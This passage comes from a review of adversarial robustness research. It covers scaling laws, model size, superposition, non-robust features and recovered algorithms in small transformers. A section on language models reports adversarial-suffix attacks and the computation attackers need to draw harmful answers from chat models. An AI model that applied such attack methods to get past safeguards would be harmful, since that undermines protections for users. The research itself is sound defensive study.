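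These laws relate smoothness to errors on the training data, whereas robust accuracy concerns new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) made some progress on it by proving that a model which has fitted noise does worse on attacked new inputs than on attacked training inputs, provided the model is smooth enough and the attack small enough. Suppose noise alone causes an average squared error of 0.04 on new data, the model's average squared error on its training data is 0.01, L is 1, and an attacker can move an input by 0.05. The attack can raise the typical training error from 0.1, the square root of 0.01, to at most 0.15. The squared error on attacked training inputs is then at most 0.0225, compared with at least 0.04 on new inputs.

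More and colleagues again obtained a limit of order n^(1/d) when they considered all functions of a given smoothness. When they considered only functions with small errors, the limit also depended on the size of the attack. They did not count parameters, so it remains unproved that a model that is robust on new inputs must be large.

### Robustness from simpler tasks

In one set of experiments, simplicity seems to help robustness. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 but merged some of the classes into "other". One network might distinguish only "dog" from "other", the next might distinguish "dog", "cat" and "other", and so on up to all ten classes. They then tested whether an attacker could make each network class a dog as something else or something else as a dog. They repeated the experiment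 20 times with the classes in different orders.

Reducing the number of classes from ten to six made little difference to robustness, but networks with four or two classes were clearly more robust. However, networks trained without attacks did slightly better on unaltered pictures when they had more classes.

Qian and colleagues used this finding to build a ten-class classifier from ten yes-or-no networks, one for each class. The classifier picks the class whose network gives the highest score. Under a strong attack with a limit on the total size of the change, robust accuracy for a small network design rose from 47.4% to 55.4%. For a larger design under the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value, it rose only from 43.2% to 44.4%. In one comparison that used a different attack, the combination did slightly worse than a single network. The researchers say the gains arise because a change that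 fools one network generally does not fool the others.

"Simple" here means having few possible outputs. A network with two outputs has almost as many weights as one with ten, and the combined classifier uses ten networks, while the classifier it is compared with uses one. The experiment therefore does not contradict Bubeck and Sellke, and the extra size may account for some of the gain. The result is still mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to understand a robust classifier, because ten detectors that each make one decision may be easier to inspect than a single network that makes all of them at once.

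### Size and robustness in image models

The usual test on CIFAR-10 applies AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with the limit of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about three points above the previous best. The same network labelled 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly.

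To find out what limits robustness, they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures. They then fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

Bartoldson and colleagues modelled a network's loss, which measures its errors, including errors under attack, as E + A / N^α + B / D^β. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. Enlarging the network reduces A / N^α and adding pictures reduces B / D^β, but neither changes E. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited training pictures of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

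A larger network is not always the best use of a fixed amount of training computation. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures, scored 71.59%, while the previous best network used the same computation and 267 million parameters to score 70.69%. Wu and colleagues suggest that engineers may get more robust models by using less data when they have too much for its dimension. These results fit poorly with that suggestion, since hundreds of millions of artificial pictures have helped on CIFAR-10.

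Part of the missing accuracy comes from invalid test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network had got wrong. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had created something that looked like a different object, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. If people got every test picture outside these 2,629 right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

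The close match may be partly luck, because there were only three raters and they were not independent of the research team. But the pictures show that a perfect score on this test would be meaningless. With the invalid pictures removed, the network scores 79.49% and people score an estimated 96.46%, so a gap of about 17 points remains.

Progress since then has been modest. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson's network as number one on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this kind of test. Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher score, 74.97%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using an image version of the transformer. One of their smaller transformers, with a third as many parameters, narrowly beat the older 267-million-parameter network. Another team added an extra step to Bartoldson's network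 and scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a different attack reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

The leaderboard also shows that size alone guarantees little robustness. Two networks of a popular design, WideResNet-28-10, have the same number of parameters, but one scores 0% after ordinary training and the other reaches 67.73% with adversarial training and 20 million artificial images. A compressed network from 2020 scored 57.14%, not far below the 59.53% of an uncompressed one from 2019. The entries differ in their training methods, so they are not a controlled experiment on size.

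### Size and robustness in language models

Researchers can test language models over a much wider range of sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They turned most of the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam or deciding whether a film review was positive, because wrong labels are easier to count than harmful answers. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of a text, and the researchers counted how often this made a correct answer wrong.

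Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to decide which of two words was longer, size made no apparent difference.

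Adversarial training had a much larger effect. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more total computation because they use more of it on each example.

Attackers benefit from computation too, and their success rose smoothly the longer they ran an attack. At every model size in the study, when a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep up by less than doubling their own. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues therefore think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues well beyond the sizes they tested.

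They also tested whether models trained against strings at the end of the text could resist strings placed elsewhere. The larger models coped fairly well with strings inserted 90% of the way through, but no model of any size reliably resisted a string at the beginning. The test was expensive, so they trained and tested each model only once. Still, a model that had learned to ignore meaningless strings should have passed. The models had apparently learned something narrower, even those with billions more parameters. Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect roughly this pattern, in which a defence holds in familiar cases and fails in an unusual one. But the result shows only that these models lacked a general rule, and a better training method might produce one.

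Success rates don't measure how much computation an attack takes. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much an attacker needs to get harmful answers to half of a set of harmful requests. They compared chat models from one family with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The attack that used the most computation needed 20 times as much against the larger model as against the smaller one. The attack that used the least needed only 2.8 times as much, and within ten tries it still succeeded on 94% of requests against the larger model, compared with 99% against the smaller.

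Even the twentyfold increase is less impressive than it sounds, because most of it probably comes from the extra compute each attempt takes, and only a small part from needing more attempts. The larger model is about 15 times the size of the smaller one, and running it takes roughly 15 times as much compute.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also found large differences between models of the same size. They tested one model with 8 billion parameters after each stage of its training. The attack that needed the fewest resources succeeded on every request at the start, on 50% after the model had trained on example answers, on 67% after a stage based on people's preferences between answers, and on 90% after the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. Extra safety training on another model reduced the success rate of one attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of the attack that needed the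 most resources from 36% to 67%.

Breaking the safety-trained model took about five times as much effort for some kinds of harm as for others. The model might have separate mechanisms for refusing different kinds of request, or it might have a single refusal mechanism and recognise some harms better than others. We cannot tell which from success rates. These models are also small by current standards, and another language model judged whether their answers were harmful.

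### What a lower bound on size implies

A model that must be large can still have a short explanation. Bubeck and Sellke's paper contains an example. To prove that their law is close to the best possible, they constructed a smooth function that fits all the training data. It places a "bump" around each training example, with a height of 1 at the example and 0 at any distance of 1 or more. The output for an input is the sum of the bumps' heights at that point, each multiplied by the label of its example.

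Storing this function takes n(d + 1) parameters, because each example has d values and a label. For data the size of CIFAR-10, that is again about 154 million. Yet the function can be described in one sentence: it answers according to the labels of nearby training examples.

The function also shows how the three meanings of "simple" differ. Its method can be described briefly, although a full copy would have to include every training example. It uses all its parameters overall, but only one bump is above zero at any given training example, so very few parts determine the answer there. It is also simple to control, since multiplying the final sum by −1 reverses every answer. The function would make a poor image classifier, because new photographs are rarely close to old ones. But it satisfies the law, so the law cannot rule out any of these kinds of simplicity.

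The law does rule out a small but complete replacement for a large model. If the law's assumptions hold, a smooth formula that summarises the model with far fewer than nd parameters cannot fit the noisy training labels as closely as the model does. Bubeck and Sellke showed that training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid this limit.

This may not matter much to the researcher, though, since some of what the summary loses is mistakes in the data. A good explanation of how a network recognises cats can leave out which frogs someone mislabelled as cats. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most widely used collections are inaccurate or mislabelled.

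Rare facts are a harder case, because a model needs parameters to store an odd but correct fact, just as it does for a mislabelled frog. A much smaller explanation may therefore have to drop some of these facts too. To this extent, the theorems support Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases.

But a large store of facts can still be easy to understand. A dictionary has hundreds of thousands of entries, and people can use and correct it because they look up every word in the same way and one entry seldom affects another. The comparison with the weather holds only if a network's parts interact so heavily that nobody can study them separately, and we cannot determine this from the number of parameters.

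A theorem could rule out a simple explanation of a robust model only by showing that the robust rule itself has no short description. Nakkiran's random table has none, but neither he nor Bubeck and Sellke prove anything similar about photographs or language. A larger network could even be easier to understand as well as more robust. If networks are vulnerable partly because they represent too many features in too few dimensions, a larger one could keep its features further apart.

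## Experiments tracing adversarial examples to overlapping features

Interference between features with overlapping directions is usually small, but an attacker can choose many tiny changes to the input that all push one feature's activation the same way. Several research groups think this explains at least some adversarial examples. If they are right, the vulnerability can be described briefly, though we would still need to know what makes some networks robust.

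### How small overlaps add up

Suppose that a network gives each feature i a direction v_i of length one, and that an input contains the feature with strength a_i. The activation is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its strength. The reading of feature j is then

reading of j = a_j + Σ a_i × (v_i · v_j), summed over every other feature i.

Everything after a_j is interference. The overlap v_i · v_j is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones, and negative for directions that point away from each other.

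If a network stores 401 features in 200 dimensions and spreads their directions as evenly as possible, any two directions overlap by about 0.05. We assume that half of these overlaps are negative. If one feature represents stop signs, a photograph without a stop sign might still activate nine other features with a strength of 1. Even if all nine raise the stop-sign reading, the interference is only about 0.45. The network can remove it by subtracting 0.5 from the reading and setting negative results to zero.

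An attacker can instead change all 400 of the other features by 0.05, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering the rest. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to the reading, so together they add 1, as much as a real stop sign would. Subtracting 0.5 no longer helps. If the directions were perpendicular, an attacker with the same limit could raise the reading only by changing the stop-sign feature itself, which would add 0.05.

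### Toy models with adjustable overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed this link between superposition and adversarial examples. They trained very small networks to reconstruct a list of numbers after passing it through a narrower layer. Each number was a feature, and most were zero in any one input. Since the researchers had chosen the features, they could read the overlaps directly from the weights. Without superposition, the weights for reconstructing the first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), but with superposition they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, ...). Each ε lets an attacker alter the reconstruction of the first feature by changing a different feature.

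Elhage and colleagues allowed attacks a tenth the size of an average input. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. But the researchers were hesitant to say how much this matters in practice, because good theories of adversarial examples that did not involve superposition already existed.

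Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea more thoroughly. They trained 30 networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, and varied how often each feature appeared in the training data, from every input to a tenth of inputs. Networks trained on rarer features packed more of them into each dimension and were more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

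In one clear exception, vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. A likely reason is that each feature then overlaps with only one other, and activity in one pushes the other's reading below zero, where the network discards it.

Gorton and Lewis also tested whether robustness affects superposition. Networks they trained on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one. But the robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable to attack than others, even when the amount of superposition is the same.

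These experiments are good evidence of cause and effect, but only in networks that reconstruct lists of numbers. A network is "vulnerable" in this sense if an attack makes its reconstruction worse, not if the attack changes a label from "panda" to something else.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same design to find out which features adversarial training removes. He made 30 features strong and the other 70 a thirtieth as strong. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four densities he tested, even where an ordinary network kept all 100. This is less surprising given the strengths he chose. The attacker could change an input by a total of about 1, while a weak feature never measured more than 0.2, so an attack could erase a weak feature or make an absent one appear present. Storing weak features would therefore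 have done little to help a network trained on such inputs.

### Measuring overlap in a real image classifier

In a toy model, Gorton and Lewis could vary superposition by changing how often each feature occurs. They couldn't do this with a real image classifier, because nobody has a full list of its features or can set how often they occur in photographs. So on a real network they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, using versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths.

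Gorton and Lewis also had to measure superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on each network's activations, allowing 8, 16 or 32 features per activation. For each number of features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this to mean that the more robust networks had less superposition, and they could think of no other explanation. But activations might also be easier to reconstruct because they vary in fewer ways. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise warns that nobody has tested for such confounding causes.

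They also counted the active autoencoder features. In the last part of the network, a strong attack raised the average count from 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. An attack that pushes many features at once should raise the count, but the sparse autoencoder may also be unreliable on inputs unlike its training data.

A different measure gave partly opposite results. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) calculated an "effective" number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder spreads its activity. Two equally active features count as 2, but if one has 90% of the activity, the pair counts as about 1.4. Adversarial training lowered this number by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes, but could double it on tasks with two. The number tended to rise in wide networks and fall in narrow ones. In a ResNet-18 trained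 on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones.

If this measure is right, a network can become more robust without reducing its superposition. But the measure, like Gorton and Lewis's, depends on the quality of the autoencoder, and neither measures the overlaps themselves. The evidence from real classifiers is much weaker than that from toy models.

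### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies the last step of a classifier, where the network scores each class by measuring the activation along that class's direction. The weights specify these directions, so the study did not need an autoencoder to find them.

Suppose that an attacker wants to change the answer from class A to class B. In a simple network whose activation is a matrix W multiplied by the input, the best change of a given total size is

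δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_B − w_A),

where w_A and w_B are the two class directions. Moving the activation along w_B − w_A raises B's score relative to A's as fast as possible. The matrix Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, converts this into a change to the input.

An example adapted from their paper has three classes in two dimensions, with one input number giving the evidence for each class. The direction for "cat" is (1, 0), for "dog" (0, 1) and for "bird" (0.71, 0.71). To turn a cat into a dog, the attacker needs to move the activation along (−1, 1). The best change lowers the cat evidence by 1, raises the dog evidence by 1 and leaves the bird evidence unchanged, because 0.71 × (−1) + 0.71 × 1 = 0. If the bird direction is (0.71, −0.71) instead, the same calculation gives about −1.41, so the attacker should lower the bird evidence more than the cat evidence. The bird evidence matters only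 because of how the network has arranged its directions, since birds are irrelevant to the choice between cats and dogs.

Stevinson and colleagues checked the formula on an artificial task in which the right answer is the class with the most evidence. They compared its predictions with attacks found by a standard search. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

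These figures are unsurprising, because the search follows the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, and in such a simple network that direction is bound to be close to the formula's answer. The formula also holds when the feature directions do not overlap, so its success cannot prove that overlap causes the vulnerability.

Better evidence comes from comparing networks with different amounts of overlap. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts to find an adversarial example failed because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer. When the network had only two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 75.8% with four classes to 11.1% with eight.

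The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer, meaning that an attack designed for one network often fools another that the attacker has never seen. According to the formula, two networks have the same best attacks if their directions differ only by a rotation, because rotating all the directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with networks that started from different random weights. When the evidence for each class occurred independently, each network arranged its directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When evidence for the classes occurred in linked pairs, 33% transferred. When the researchers arranged the classes in a ring and made neighbours tend to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

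They then passed the final activation of vision transformers through a narrow layer, so that the networks had to compute scores for the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 2, 3, 5 or 10 numbers. One attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects well when the layer had 2 numbers (correlation 0.89) but poorly when it had 10 (correlation 0.16).

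A network can also have this problem without a narrow layer. Engineers often penalise large weights during training. A stronger penalty made the activations vary in fewer dimensions, and as the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

But reducing the overlap did little to improve robustness. Attacks of up to 2/255 cut accuracy from 57.6% to 11.5% in the network with the narrowest layer, and from 89.1% to 13.8% in the one with the widest. The narrow network therefore lost about 80% of its correct answers and the wide one about 85%. In these networks, overlap between the class directions seems to affect what an attack looks like more than whether it succeeds. Overlap in earlier layers might matter more, but the experiment did not measure it.

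Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Nakkiran's first constructed task is a clear example of vulnerability without superposition. The classifier computes only a single total, so no two features have to share space, but an attacker can still fool it.

### Fragile patterns in the data

The best-known rival explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use "feature" more broadly, for any number that can be computed from a picture. A feature f is useful if it helps to predict the label. With labels of 1 and −1, this means the label multiplied by f is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker's small changes to the picture can destroy or reverse this relation, as with the extra number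 in Nakkiran's random-table task. Ilyas and colleagues argue that photographs contain many non-robust features, which people do not notice but ordinary networks rely on.

In one experiment, they altered each CIFAR-10 picture slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave all pictures of a given class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the features people can see would get the test pictures wrong. The network trained on this version still got 43.7% right.

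The only useful information in the training pictures was in the attacks. Since the new network learned from them, the attacks must have contained patterns that help to identify cats in ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis instead suggest that an attack combines small amounts of many useful features that happen to interfere with the target, and that a new network can learn from those features.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the patterns that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with some robustness. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Their network had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at a perturbation limit of 3/255, compared with 3.7% after training on the original pictures. At the standard limit of 8/255, its robust accuracy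 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

On this account, attacks transfer because networks that learn from similar photographs pick up the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

Some attacks do not use such patterns. Nakkiran devised attacks that fool one network but not copies trained from different starting weights. Crawford and colleagues made mislabelled pictures with these attacks, and networks trained on them scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about as well as guessing.

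To find out how common such attacks are, they tested ordinary attacks on four copies of the target network. At a perturbation limit of 3/255, about 32% of the successful attacks hardly affected the copies, but at 8/255 only 0.1% did. Weak attacks often use a quirk of one network, while stronger ones mostly use patterns that the copies share. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that discourages such quirks, reduced the share at 3/255 from 32% to 8% but did not make the shared patterns harder to manipulate.

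The patterns also depend on how engineers train the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained by other methods, and that attacks hardly transfer from one training method to another. This is hard to explain if the data alone cause adversarial examples.

### Do the explanations compete?

Another explanation for adversarial examples is that in high-dimensional spaces, even rare errors can lie close to most inputs. For example, if inputs are spread evenly over a sphere with 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has, and a classifier is wrong on one input in 1,000, then at least half of all inputs are near a misclassified one, at a distance of no more than about 6% of the sphere's radius.

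This could explain why adversarial examples exist for so many kinds of network, but it assumes that the data are spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs are not. It also does not explain why an attack on one network should fool another. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a more robust network even though the pictures had as many dimensions as before, so dimension alone cannot explain why networks are vulnerable.

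Other researchers study the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where a network's answer changes from one class to another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in 2016 that these boundaries are nearly flat close to the data, so an attacker can cross one by moving an input almost straight towards it. This explains why simple searches find attacks so easily, but not why the boundaries are so close to the data.

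These explanations can mostly be combined. Photographs contain fragile patterns, a network stores them in overlapping directions, and the overlaps help determine where its decision boundaries lie. Stevinson and colleagues present their account as a complement to the others.

The one real disagreement is about what makes a pattern fragile. Ilyas and colleagues hold that it depends on the data and on which changes the attacker may make. Stevinson and colleagues hold that it depends on what the pattern overlaps with, so the same pattern could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Deciding between them would require changing the overlaps in a large network without changing its data or features, which nobody can yet do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* leaves open how common the superposition mechanism is in deep networks.

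### Why robust networks are easier to interpret

Adversarially trained image classifiers are much easier to interpret than ordinary ones. Their neurons more often correspond to concepts that people recognise, and maps of how much a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer look more meaningful to people.

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could explain this. If adversarial training leaves fewer features in the same space, each neuron is more likely to have a single meaning. But Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes increases the number of effective features, which casts doubt on this as a general explanation. Bereska's group suggests that robust networks may instead replace uninterpretable patterns with richer, interpretable ones.

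Ilyas and colleagues studied a simple mathematical case in which superposition plays no part. Suppose pictures come in two classes and we measure only brightness and fine texture. The average picture has a brightness of 1 and a texture of 0.2 in one class, and −1 and −0.2 in the other. Within each class, brightness has a standard deviation of 1 and texture only 0.05, so texture is the more reliable clue, and the best classifier gives it 80 times the weight of brightness. The classifier responds almost entirely to texture, although a person would say that the classes differ mainly in brightness, and an attacker can reverse the texture with a small change.

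Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if brightness and texture both varied more than they do. This hardly affects brightness, which already varies a lot, but makes texture much less reliable. At one moderate setting of their formula, texture gets only about twice the weight of brightness, so the classifier responds to something closer to the difference a person would notice.

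They conclude that as long as a network relies on fragile patterns, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. For example, an explanation of an ordinary classifier in terms of ears and tails would leave out some of what the classifier uses.

### A simple cause without a simple account of robustness

Interference can be described briefly, because one formula gives the effect of every feature on every reading. It also involves the kind of connections that Hendrycks and Hiscott emphasise, which are numerous and individually too weak to matter. But within a single layer these weak effects add up, so a researcher who knows the feature directions can predict the total without running the whole network. In this respect, interference is easier to predict than their comparison with the weather would suggest.

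Explaining why a network is robust is harder. For the toy classifier with as many dimensions as classes, the explanation is simply that each class has its own direction. Large networks don't have enough dimensions for this. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the language model Llama 3 8B selects from more than 128,000 tokens using activations of 4,096 numbers. The token directions have to overlap unless the model is made far wider or most of its tokens are removed.

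Adversarial training does not easily remove all superposition either. Elhage and colleagues removed it all from their toy models only by training on attacks 80% as large as the input. A large model also has too many overlaps for anyone to inspect. The 30 million features Anthropic found in one model form about 450 trillion pairs.

Larger models also tend to store more features, which takes up some of their extra capacity. Stevinson and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders need larger dictionaries for larger models, and they expect superposition to persist as models grow. This may partly explain why increasing size alone improved robustness so little in the language models that Howe and colleagues tested.

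Perfectly separating a network's features does not guarantee that it is robust. The classifier that relied on texture had no overlapping features and was still easy to attack. To explain why a network is robust, researchers would also have to identify the patterns it relies on and explain why an attacker cannot change them. The formula for interference does not help with either task.

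## Small networks whose learned algorithm has been recovered

On a few small tasks, researchers have worked out almost exactly what a network relies on. The best-known example is addition on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock because the count starts again at 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to do this on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The network had one layer, four attention heads, 512 neurons and more than 200,000 weights.

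### How the network adds

The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a gets an angle of a × k/113 of a full turn, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It then adds the angles of the two numbers with identities from school trigonometry, where w = 2πk/113:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

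The attention heads and neurons carry out these multiplications. The output weights compare the resulting angle with the angle of each possible answer c and give c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if the angles match and lower if they don't.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 on this clock. One of the network's frequencies is 14, which gives 100 an angle of 12 full turns plus 140.2° and 50 an angle of 6 full turns plus 70.1°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, (−0.768, 0.640) and (0.341, 0.940). The first identity gives −0.768 × 0.341 − 0.640 × 0.940, or about −0.86, which is the cosine of 210.3°. The number 37 has exactly this angle, so it scores 1.

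At this frequency, however, the angle of the wrong answer 45 is only 3.2° from that of the right answer, 37, so 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses four more frequencies: 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the two angles are 172° apart, and 45 scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4.

### How the researchers checked it

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by splitting the network's weights and activations into waves. Nearly all of the neurons' influence on the answer passed through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only these ten directions halved the network's loss, while removing only these ten made the network do worse than random guessing. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each used a single frequency, which raised the loss by 3% and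 did not change the accuracy.

The algorithm reduces to a short description, a line of mathematics plus five frequencies and their strengths. It still uses most of the network's neurons, so it does not reduce to a few parts, at least if the parts are neurons. Removing the ten directions stops the network from adding, so they also provide a kind of simple control.

A good fit does not always identify the algorithm, though. *On the geometry and topology of representations*, a 2025 paper on modular addition, contrasts the method above, called the Clock, with another called the Pizza. A Pizza network adds the two stored points instead of their angles. Points on opposite sides of the circle then cancel out, so the strength of the answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock's waves explain 81% of the variation in an artificial Pizza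 network's outputs. A direct measure of how little the answer's strength depends on the distance between the numbers separates the two methods much better. Earlier researchers had reported scores of 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza network, and every network in the 2026 study scored at least 0.976.

Researchers can also miss a simple algorithm by looking for the wrong kind of pattern. Networks that multiply on a clock seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that they turn multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which is 5 on this clock, the same as 2 × 6 = 12. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, only a few frequencies remain.

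### Why it answers pairs it has not seen

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. It soon got all of its training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The network can add 100 and 50 even if it has never seen them together, whereas a memorised table would have no entry for that pair. About 68 of the training pairs contain 100, and a similar number contain 50, which is enough for the network to learn an angle for each. It can then combine the two angles using the same rule it uses for every other pair.

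Training penalised large weights, which favoured the rule over the table because the rule needs smaller ones. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never switched to the rule. Nanda and colleagues also removed the five frequencies from the network's outputs at different points in training. From about 1,400 passes onwards, this made its answers on the training pairs increasingly worse, although its accuracy on new pairs did not jump until roughly 8,000 passes later. The internal measurements therefore showed a change that ordinary testing missed. But the researchers could make these measurements only once they knew the finished algorithm, and they could not predict when accuracy on new pairs would jump.

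At least one much larger model also does arithmetic with a small circuit. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a circuit of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model uses this circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

### Short programs and longer inputs

A network that has learned a general rule should solve longer problems than those it trained on. Transformers do this on some tasks and fail on others. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed that this depends on how easily a transformer can express the rule. They wrote programs in RASP-L, a small language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it allows only very simple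 operations on positions in the text.

*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou et al., 2023) conjectures that a transformer will probably handle inputs longer than those it was trained on if a single transformer can do the task at every length, the task has a short program in RASP-L (a language built from operations that transformers can easily learn), and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the data but fails on other inputs. The networks in the study did well on four tasks with short programs (counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol, and copying a list without repeats). Networks trained to count sequences of up to 50 numbers could count 100 almost perfectly. Networks trained on addition, or on deciding whether a list has an even number of 1s, did no better than chance once the input was five tokens longer than in training.

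Zhou and colleagues then changed the hard tasks so that short programs could solve them, which is a better test than sorting known results into two groups. For addition, they labelled each digit's position and had the network write the answer from right to left, as people do on paper. Most networks trained on sums of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, even when every column carried. With the digits in the usual order, the same labels did not help on these sums.

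In another test, the network had to say whether 20 bits were all 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so it could have ignored them. It still got every answer right when one of the last five was 0. The short program looks for a 0 anywhere in the list, and ignoring five positions would make it longer.

This supports the idea that networks extend simple rules to new cases, but what counts as "simple" depends on the network's design. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better results on addition and on counting 1s from networks that run the same layers repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues also say that they predict behaviour and do not claim that the weights resemble the program. And nobody can generally find the shortest program for a task, so a task that seems to lack a short program may have one that hasn't been found.

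Later researchers addressed this last problem with C-RASP, a more formal language based on counting. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a procedure that takes any task a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do and determines whether a C-RASP program exists for it. In the paper's experiments, transformers handled inputs much longer than those they were trained on when the task had a program, but their accuracy collapsed when it did not.

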